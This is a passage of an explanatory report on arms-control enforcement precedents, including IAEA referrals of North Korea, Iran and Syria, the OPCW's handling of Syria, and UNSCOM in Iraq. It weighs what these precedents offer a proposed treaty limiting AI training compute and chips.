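# Arms-control enforcement precedents and what they offer an AI treaty

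## The five steps of treaty enforcement and the AI limits they would serve

Arms-control treaties are agreements by which states limit, ban or destroy weapons, or accept outside checks on the industries that could make them. Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence about whether a state has breached a treaty. Enforcement is what other states and international bodies do to stop, penalise or reverse a breach once they have that evidence. Treasa Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, explains that enforcement is hard because no authority above states can punish them, so the parties to each treaty devise their own methods. They have tried reporting offenders to the UN Security Council, imposing inspections on a defeated country, arranging for lifted sanctions to return by default, and giving members a right to demand an inspection at short notice.

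Some researchers want a treaty to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models and the chips used for it. No known treaty gives an international body the power to enforce such limits, and proposals for one rely heavily on precedents from nuclear and chemical arms control. How far those precedents support an AI treaty depends on what happened when states used the existing enforcement procedures or chose not to.

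### The treaties and the bodies behind them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Its nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, and its other members promise not to acquire them. The treaty has no organisation of its own, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an older body whose statute dates from 1956, checks compliance. Every non-nuclear member must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which lets inspectors check that nuclear material and facilities are used only for peaceful purposes. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director-General, who informs the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. The Board then reports the case to the member states, the UN General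 Assembly and the Security Council. It can also suspend a state's technical assistance or membership rights.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to implement it. All members sit in the OPCW's Conference, 41 of them sit on its Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat carries out inspections. The Conference can decide on measures to bring a state back into compliance, and in grave and urgent cases the Council can take the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

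Both paths lead to the Security Council because only it can compel a state to comply. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council determines that a threat to peace exists, it can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, or authorise force. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a resolution.

Under both treaties, inspectors supply technical findings, and governments then vote on whether those findings show a violation. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium calls this process ultimately political.

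### From detection to restored compliance

The American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains from a violation. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, he asked what would follow detection, and wrote that a government planning a breach will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

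Treaty enforcement has five steps. First, someone must detect the breach. A treaty body must then make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that the state has broken its obligations. Next, states must decide on a response, and then they must impose a penalty. Finally, the offender must return to compliance. A failure at any step can leave the violator better off than if it had complied.

Each step can fail in a different way. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, observes that detection in 1961 meant watching a few Soviet test sites, whereas later treaties cover many countries and activities whose boundaries are unclear. For example, defensive work on biological agents is legal but can look much like offensive work. Findings depend on whether other governments trust the evidence. The Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies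 that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and Roberts thinks the episode damaged American credibility for years. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to agree to penalties.

Deciding on a response takes a coalition, but few states see every breach as a threat. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed only a limited political interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

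Iklé divided responses to a violation into those that restore the military position and those that go further and punish. Restoring the position is a weak deterrent, because a cheat gains if it goes unnoticed and, if caught, ends up roughly where it would have stood without a treaty. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment deters better, but the injured states must spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race. He expected economic sanctions to sway cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and doubted that governments would keep sanctions up for long.

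The response to Syria's chemical weapons went through all five steps. After a severe attack on Ghouta in August 2013, Russia and the United States pressed Syria into joining the CWC, and by 2016 international teams had overseen the destruction or conversion of everything it declared. Doubts about the declaration had surfaced by 2014. An OPCW mission investigated 74 alleged attacks and confirmed chemical weapons use in 20 of them. A joint UN–OPCW team identified the perpetrators of six attacks, including four by the government, before a Russian veto ended its mandate in 2017. OPCW members then voted by majority to create their own attribution team. They later suspended several of Syria's membership rights, recommended limits on trade in certain chemicals and took the matter to the Security Council. At the end of 2024, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Syria's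 declaration was still incomplete. In 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, an interim government promised to eliminate what remained.

Detection and findings worked well in Syria. The Security Council veto blocked one way to respond. OPCW members found another, but they could impose only modest penalties.

### Do treaties need penalties?

Scholars disagree about how much the later steps matter. The "managerial" school holds that most states mean to keep their treaties and that punishment is mostly irrelevant. Its best-known statement is *On Compliance*, by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993). They treat a propensity to comply as a working assumption, and argue that nobody can prove either that states usually comply or that they comply only when it suits them. They ask, for example, how one should count Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia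 against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give two reasons for their assumption. Recalculating the advantages of complying for every decision takes a lot of work, so bureaucracies follow established rules. States also consent to the treaties they sign, usually after long internal bargaining that shapes what they take their interests to be.

Chayes and Chayes argue that breaches tend to come from vague treaty language, from governments that lack the capacity to carry out what they signed, or from changes nobody controlled. Their remedies are clearer rules, technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and openness. They describe sanctions as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy". They also argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" overall level of compliance, given the interests at stake, rather than perfect compliance.

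The main reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accept that compliance is generally good but argue that this tells us little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare the managerial scholars to a school-board member who favours cuts to music budgets. She finds that orchestras in her district, which now rehearse far less, play about as few wrong notes at concerts as those in a district that made no cuts, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Likewise, if states mostly sign treaties that require little, they will comply without much threat of punishment. The important measure is a treaty's "depth", the distance between what it demands and what states would have done anyway.

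They illustrate the point with a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 percent. Both gain from a mutual cut, but each gains more, briefly, by cheating while the other complies. The threat that holds the treaty together is that the other side will abandon it for a time. In simplified notation, that threat works if

G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where G is the one-off gain from cheating, B is the benefit per period that the cheat forgoes while cooperation lapses, n is the number of periods the lapse lasts, and δ is the weight a country gives to the next period relative to the present one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent then needs a punishment of two periods. As the cut deepens, G grows faster than B and the punishment must lengthen. Even an endless punishment has a finite weight, because the sum in brackets can never exceed 19, and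 the deepest cut it can sustain in their model is 37.19 percent. The particular figures depend on their assumptions about tariffs. The general result, that deeper agreements need harsher penalties, is the part that carries over to arms control.

The two schools disagree most directly about exposure. The managerial school claims that a high chance of discovery deters even a deliberate cheat, with or without sanctions, because discovery reduces what the cheat can expect to gain. Iklé would answer that discovery reduces the gain only if somebody acts on it. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States with North Korea in the 1990s, offers some support for Iklé's view. Roberts reports that Gallucci credited sanctions with an instrumental role in moving North Korea's leaders. That is a negotiator's judgement rather than a controlled test, but the selection argument of Downs and his co-authors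 seriously weakens any inference from a good general compliance record to a demanding treaty, and the managerial school has no comparable answer for states that sign intending to cheat. Its remedies are still the sensible ones for states that break rules through confusion or incapacity.

### What counts as having worked

In arguments about precedent, "worked" often shifts between several meanings, which three tests can separate. The procedure test is whether the steps followed the treaty or resolution. The behaviour test is whether the state stopped or reversed the breach. The attribution test is whether there is evidence that the procedure caused the change, such as records of the leaders' reasoning, a close match in timing, or the absence of a better explanation.

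Attribution is usually the hardest test to pass. For each violation, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US research organisation, asks whether the response was effective. It also asks what tools the violator had to resist the response, whether one side cared more about the outcome, and whether combining inducements with penalties worked better than using either alone. Any of these three factors can explain a result that looks like the work of a treaty body.

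Syria is a mixed case. OPCW members used the convention's compliance procedures, so the case largely passes the procedure test. Syria partly changed its behaviour between 2013 and 2016, when it gave up its declared stocks. But that change followed pressure from two great powers before Syria had joined the convention, and its 2025 promise followed a change of government, so neither is good evidence that an OPCW finding can change a state's behaviour.

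### A draft limit on AI training and chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose AI limits specific enough to assess whether these procedures could enforce them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-governmental group that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Their draft, published in November 2025, has no legal force. They call their numbers best guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

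The main limit is a compute threshold, which caps the arithmetic used in a training run, the computation that sets a model's parameters. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The draft has several thresholds.

| Computation in the run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
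| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP (also written 1e24) | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

Existing models have a separate line because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, but a treaty could still forbid large modifications. The ban would also have covered new models of the time. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

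FLOP counts the total work in a run. The draft also restricts chips, measured in H100-equivalents, to limit how fast anyone can do that work without being monitored. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and one H100-equivalent is its speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A group of chips that share a site, have fast links between them or work together on a task counts as a covered cluster if it has more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. States would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities that are open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals.

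An owner who stays under the chip limit could pass the reporting threshold unnoticed but would struggle to reach the ban. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and on a realistic but optimistic estimate, a training run uses about half of the available speed. Sixteen H100s training at 8-bit precision would therefore perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly their full 16-bit speed. At that rate they would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

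By the same arithmetic, a larger cluster of 1,000 undeclared H100s would cross the ban threshold in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. To find sites of around 1,000, the draft relies on sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It also provides for its own council and penalties to deal with violations.

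The threshold would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, two years from now a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. They would therefore also restrict research on training methods and let officials lower the thresholds.

By the standard of Downs and his co-authors, this is a very deep agreement. It would stop companies and governments from doing what they are already doing at great expense, and the reward for cheating could be large. The managerial idea of an acceptable level of compliance still applies to minor breaches. The proposal sets the ban below the scale it treats as dangerous, so a laboratory that miscounts its FLOP, or a firm that forgets to register twenty chips, calls for correction more than punishment.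 It allows no such tolerance for an attempt at superintelligence, on the view that not even one can be allowed to succeed. Iklé's distinction matters more for such an attempt than it did for weapons, because restoring the balance after a detected breach would mean that the other parties resume training too, which is the race the agreement is supposed to prevent.

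## Referral from the IAEA to the UN Security Council

The strongest step the IAEA can take when a state will not answer its inspectors is to refer the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's Board of Governors has reported six states since 1991, North Korea and Iran more than once. The Council issued binding orders within a year of a report only to Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2006.

### The route from Vienna to New York

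Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to remedy the breach at once and must report it to the Security Council. If the state has not corrected the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment.

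The standard safeguards agreement, a model text that the IAEA published in 1972 for members of the NPT, sets a lower threshold for reporting a state than the Statute does. Under its paragraph 19, the Board may report a state if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons, even if the Board has not found that the state broke a rule. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. Paragraph 19 uses "may" where the Statute uses "shall", which leaves room to argue over whether the Board can hold a report back. Article III.B.4 of the Statute adds a general duty to notify the Council of questions within its competence.

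The Board decides by a simple majority of members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, and no state has a veto. In June 2025, 19 of the 35 members voted to find Iran in non-compliance, over the opposition of Russia, China and Burkina Faso (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). The Board can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council in one resolution, as it did with North Korea in 1993 and Syria in 2011. It can also report the state later, as it has done twice with Iran, and states then use the interval to bargain.

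The Council can decide how to respond to the report, if at all. Nine of its fifteen members can put the matter on the agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Substantive decisions need nine votes and no veto. The Council can agree a statement, make a request, or act under Chapter VII of the Charter. Within that chapter, Article 40 covers provisional measures, Article 41 covers sanctions and Article 42 covers force.

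### Non-compliance has no fixed definition

Neither the IAEA Statute nor the standard safeguards agreement defines non-compliance. Safeguards breaches range from late paperwork to a hidden weapons programme, and a rule that covered all of them would require the Board to report many accounting errors to the Security Council. So the Board weighs how much material is involved, whether the state hid it on purpose, and how well the state has cooperated since. Directors General have usually listed a state's "failures" and left the Board to choose the legal term.

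The IAEA Board has been inconsistent about which cases it reports to the Security Council. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium with lasers in 2000, at one point to 77 percent, and had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. It had reported neither experiment. The Director General called this a matter of serious concern, and the Board agreed, but it made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the case to the Council. In early 2005 inspectors reported that Egypt had for years left uranium materials and irradiation experiments out of its declarations, and the Board again made no finding or report. Yet in 1992 it had informed the Council about roughly 100 milligrams of plutonium in Romania, a seventh of the South Korean amount. Both amounts of plutonium were far below the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

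The Board's decision not to report South Korea to the Security Council was probably political. South Korea was an American ally, and in 2004 few Western governments wanted to put it in the same class as Iran. Defenders of the decision point out that the experiments were small and long finished, and that Seoul had admitted to them. But Romania had made a similar admission, and the Board still reported its case for information, without requesting action. It could have done the same with South Korea with little downside.

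No outside judge corrects such inconsistencies. Dunworth finds it striking how rarely states take weapons disputes to external bodies such as the International Court of Justice. An AI limit stated in FLOP would leave less to interpretation than a duty to cooperate does, since a training run either passed 10²⁴ operations or it did not. But if a laboratory reported late or withheld its logs, inspectors would be unable to tell whether the run had passed the limit, and the difficulty would return. Most of the hard nuclear cases have involved late or withheld information of this kind.

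### The record

| State and date of report | Board decision (for–against–abstaining) | Council response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Resolution adopted | Resolution 707 (August 1991) condemned the breach and demanded full disclosure | Inspectors dismantled the programme under the ceasefire terms |
| Romania, June 1992 | Report for information | None | New government had already disclosed the breach |
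| North Korea, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Resolution 825 (May 1993) asked it to reconsider leaving the NPT | Withdrawal suspended; reactor frozen under a 1994 deal with the United States |
| North Korea, February 2003 | 31–0–2 | No action on the report | Nuclear test in October 2006, then sanctions |
| Libya, March 2004 | Consensus, for information | Statement welcoming its disarmament | Weapons programme dismantled |
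| Iran, February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Demand in July 2006, sanctions from December 2006 | Enrichment grew; negotiated limits in 2015 |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Closed discussion, no action | No answers while Assad ruled |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Meeting in October 2026 | Access still refused in November 2026 |

The cases of Iraq, Romania and Libya ended well, but the referrals contributed little to those outcomes. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council had imposed inspections on it three months before the Board voted. Romania's breach dated from a dictatorship that had fallen in 1989. Libya had renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain, and the Board praised it for doing so in its resolution. North Korea, Iran and Syria resisted, so their cases better show what a referral can do.

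### North Korea: withdrawal and a bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Samples from its Yongbyon complex suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs appeared to show two hidden waste stores. The IAEA asked for a special inspection, meaning access beyond a state's declared sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT.

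The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council the same day, with only China and Libya opposed. In May the Council passed Resolution 825, with China abstaining. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but did not threaten any consequences. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it after direct talks with the United States.

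A year later North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past plutonium production. The Board suspended most technical assistance, and North Korea left the IAEA, though not the NPT. Washington began seeking other governments' support for Council sanctions. The crisis ended in October 1994 with a bilateral deal, the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze the reactor and its reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The Council had adopted no sanctions by then, so the sanctions that Gallucci credited with moving North Korea's leaders cannot have been the Council's, and UN sanctions could have influenced the outcome only as a threat.

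The freeze held for eight years. In late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme, the country expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

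The Board reported North Korea to the Council again on 12 February 2003, with no votes against. Council members discussed the case in April but took no action, with China opposed to pressure. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device. Five days later the Council unanimously imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718, thirteen and a half years after the first referral. The sanctions grew much tougher over the following decade, while North Korea carried out five more tests.

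This is the worst failure in the record, and it came from delay in the Security Council rather than poor detection. Inspectors caught the false declaration within months of their first visits, and the Board acted within weeks of the refusal.

### Iran, 2006–2010: a demand, then sanctions

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and by late 2003 the IAEA had established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for eighteen years. The IAEA Board did not make a finding of non-compliance while Britain, France and Germany negotiated a pause in enrichment. The pause broke down in August 2005. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with Russia and China among the 12 abstainers, but put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia and China in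 favour.

They kept their new position at the Security Council. The Council first issued a statement, then made a binding demand, and then imposed sanctions, which it widened as Iran continued to enrich uranium.

| Resolution | Vote | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 (July 2006) | 14–1–0 | Demand that Iran suspend enrichment within a month |
| 1737 (December 2006) | 15–0–0 | Ban on nuclear and missile supplies; first asset freezes |
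| 1747 (March 2007) | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes |
| 1803 (March 2008) | 14–0–1 | Travel bans; cargo inspections; wider supply ban |
| 1835 (September 2008) | 15–0–0 | Repetition of the earlier demands |
| 1929 (June 2010) | 12–2–1 | Ban on heavy weapons sales to Iran; a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |

Russia and China voted for all six resolutions on Iran, but only after negotiating weaker terms. Resolution 1737, for example, made an exception for the power reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr. The resolutions came with an offer of trade and nuclear cooperation if Iran stopped enriching uranium.

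Iran kept expanding its enrichment programme after the referral. In April 2006 it was running one cascade of 164 centrifuges, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. It also responded to the referral by ending its voluntary use of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, so the IAEA saw less of the programme. Serious negotiations began only after US and EU sanctions had cut into Iran's oil sales and banking from 2012. The Council's measures contributed to that pressure, because the EU built its 2010 sanctions on Resolution 1929, but nobody can isolate their effect.

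In the 2015 nuclear deal, the major powers accepted limited enrichment by Iran, which the Council had forbidden for nine years. Under Resolution 2231, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the earlier resolutions would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. They came back into force on 28 September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

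### Syria: no Council action

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles produced by human activity. Syria called the building an ordinary military site, cleared the rubble and refused further visits. In May 2011 the Director General concluded that it had very likely been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared.

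On 9 June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Fewer than half of the Board's members supported the resolution, and Russia and China voted against it. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten peace. The Council discussed the matter in a closed meeting in July and took no action.

The Russian objection has some force, because the Council's powers depend on a threat to peace and the reactor had been in ruins for almost four years, but it does not settle the case. The Board also wanted to know where the reactor's fuel was and whether other sites had served it, and Syria left those questions unanswered while Bashar al-Assad was in power. In June 2025, six months after his fall, the new government promised inspectors the access they had sought. Syria's conduct on chemical weapons also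 changed after the change of government.

### The second referral of Iran

Iran's second referral also followed a finding and a delay, but sources disagree on the date of the finding. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to bombed sites. The Associated Press report *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), published by ABC News, dates it to June 2025.

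The Board's resolutions show that it found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the resolution of 12 June 2025, "finds" that Iran's failures since 2019 constitute non-compliance under Article XII.C. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026), the resolution of 10 June 2026, only "recalls" that finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied the non-compliance.

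The Board made its finding on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel first struck Iran's nuclear sites. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), Esmaeil Baghaei, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, argued that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, but the attacks cannot have caused violations found before they began. The finding rested on uranium traces at three undeclared sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which Iran had failed to explain for six years. The IAEA linked the traces to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s and did not accuse Iran of building a weapon in 2025. The Board also relied on the lower bar in Iran's safeguards agreement, which is met when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

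Iran has a better argument about what happened after the strikes. Inspectors have since been unable to check its stock of highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA estimated at 440.9 kilograms just before the attacks. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said that military operations made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*. This is a serious argument for a bombed enrichment hall in a country still at war. It is weaker for facilities that nobody attacked, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Council that Iran was withholding information about and access to all of these except the Bushehr power plant.

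The Board reported its finding to the Security Council almost fifteen months after making it. In a joint statement published by the UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany called the report a mandatory duty under the Statute. They said the Board had put it off in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026 to give Iran time to change course. Over the last of these intervals, Iran allowed no field inspections. The four governments had themselves drafted the 2025 resolution that postponed the report, so they had treated the duty as flexible while that seemed useful.

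On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. Grossi was to send the Council the new resolution, the two earlier ones and his latest report. IntelliNews points out that the referral imposed no sanctions by itself. It also gave the Council little new information, since the Council had been receiving Grossi's reports on Iran for months and the sanctions of 2006–2010 were already back in force on paper.

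Applying those sanctions proved harder, and the Council was stuck. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, described the committee responsible as paralysed when the referral arrived. China and Russia then vetoed an American-backed panel of experts on the sanctions. The General Assembly, which reviews every veto, debated this one on 1 October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

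The Council met to discuss the referral on 27 October. Russia and China tried to stop the meeting but lost the procedural vote by 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Grossi asked Iran to give the IAEA access without further delay. Russia called the meeting unlawful, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026). Iran's representative, Amir Saeid Iravani, accused the Council of a double standard for staying silent about the strikes, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

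Three weeks later, on 18 November, Grossi said that Iran had still not provided the information or access he needed, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran held that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat. No new Council measure against Iran had become public by then.

### Legitimacy against the veto

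Supporters of referral argue that the Board's credibility depends on it. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, defended the September vote on this ground and also said that the Statute required it. If the Board finds a breach and never reports it, other governments may conclude that safeguards are optional. Referral also opens the way to sanctions that bind every UN member. Some governments restrict trade only when the Council tells them to, and banks and shipping firms find a UN order harder to dismiss than an American one. The best evidence is Iran between 2006 and 2010, when the Council created obligations that no group of Western states could have created alone.

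Critics reply that a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any action after a referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention research organisation, called the September resolution "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because he expected Russia and China to block anything that followed. A referral that brings no penalty can also leave inspectors knowing less than before, since states that feel cornered tend to cut back inspections. Iran reacted to the June 2025 finding by announcing a new enrichment site, as DW reported. On 20 November 2025, the day the Board passed another resolution, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian site's Persian version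 of a report by Grossi.

Agreement among the permanent members, not the strength of the evidence, predicts what the Security Council will do with a referral. A referral can give that agreement legal form but cannot produce it. The two Iranian referrals are close to a fair test, because the state and the procedure were the same and both complaints began with undeclared nuclear work and poor cooperation. In 2006 Russia and China voted for the referral, and sanctions followed within eleven months. In 2026 they voted against it, and the Council could agree only to hold a meeting. Much else had changed in those twenty years, above all the war, but the cases of Syria and North Korea fit the same pattern.

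Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, has proposed that the Council agree on a general resolution before any particular case arises. The resolution would automatically widen inspectors' powers over any state that the Board found in non-compliance and that had not corrected the problem. Permanent members might accept such a rule more easily when no ally is accused, but the Council has never adopted one.

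An AI treaty that borrowed this procedure would run into the veto sooner than the NPT did. The five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and they accept safeguards only voluntarily, so the Board has never had to report one of them. A limit on large training runs would apply mainly to the United States and China, where companies carry out most of them. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII, so either country could veto sanctions against itself.

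## Imposed inspections in Iraq under UNSCOM

The Security Council gave inspectors their widest powers in 1991, when its permanent members agreed with one another and Iraq had just lost a war. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out the following February. The Council then created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA set up an Action Team to do the same for the nuclear programme. Inspectors worked in Iraq until the effort collapsed in December 1998. Many officials and commentators judged it a failure, but searches after the American-led invasion of 2003 found that Iraq had no stockpiles left.

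### The ceasefire terms

Iraq's obligations came from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687*, which passed on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1 with two abstentions. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required Iraq to accept the destruction, removal or disabling of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. Iraq also had to give up all work on nuclear weapons and hand its weapons-usable nuclear material to the IAEA. The formal ceasefire would take effect only when Iraq accepted these terms.

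Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. Inspectors would check the declarations on site, and UNSCOM could add any location it chose, including nuclear sites. The Action Team therefore relied on UNSCOM to designate undeclared nuclear sites and to provide logistical help. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996) blames this division of labour for turf battles between the two bodies. He is a former UNSCOM inspector and thinks UNSCOM should have led the whole effort.

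The Council also made Iraq's oil exports depend on disarmament. It had banned trade with Iraq in August 1990, and under Resolution 687 the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed and approved a scheme to compensate victims of the invasion. Any permanent member could therefore use its veto, which usually shields states from sanctions, to keep the embargo in place.

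Resolution 687 left the details of access open. UN officials settled them in an exchange of letters, which Iraq signed in May 1991 under an implicit threat of renewed force. Inspectors could now enter any site without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. Inspectors could also keep documents, question staff, take samples, fly over the country and install cameras. Iraq obstructed them anyway, and in August the UN Security Council responded with *Resolution 707 (1991)*. The resolution demanded unrestricted access to any area, record or vehicle, and told Iraq to stop moving or destroying evidence. It also ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

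In October 1991, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 715, which approved plans for ongoing monitoring after the first inspections. The Council also asked UNSCOM, the IAEA and its own sanctions committee to devise a way to track future sales to Iraq of goods with possible weapons uses. Iraq did not accept the resolution until November 1993.

### How the inspectors worked

UNSCOM was small for its task. According to Stephen Black, a former staff member, in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's collection *Iraq* (2002), it had about 50 staff at its New York headquarters, another 50 support staff in Bahrain and Baghdad, and a budget of roughly $30 million a year. Governments lent most of its inspectors and equipment free of charge. UNSCOM sent more than 250 teams to Iraq. The Action Team had about a dozen staff and at most $3 million a year.

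Inspectors started from Iraq's declarations, which were false from the beginning. Iraq denied having any nuclear work beyond what the IAEA already inspected, and said that its biological research had been defensive and had employed ten scientists. Inspectors could still learn from false declarations by comparing them with other evidence. For example, UNSCOM noticed that Iraq's list of biological staff had senior officials and technicians but no middle managers, and inferred that Iraq was hiding people. It eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

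UNSCOM drew up a material balance for weapons and their ingredients. It added what Iraq had imported and produced, then subtracted what Iraq had used and what inspectors could confirm as destroyed. Iraq had to explain any remainder. Many of the import figures came from foreign companies that had sold to Iraq before the war, so Iraq could not change them to match its own account.

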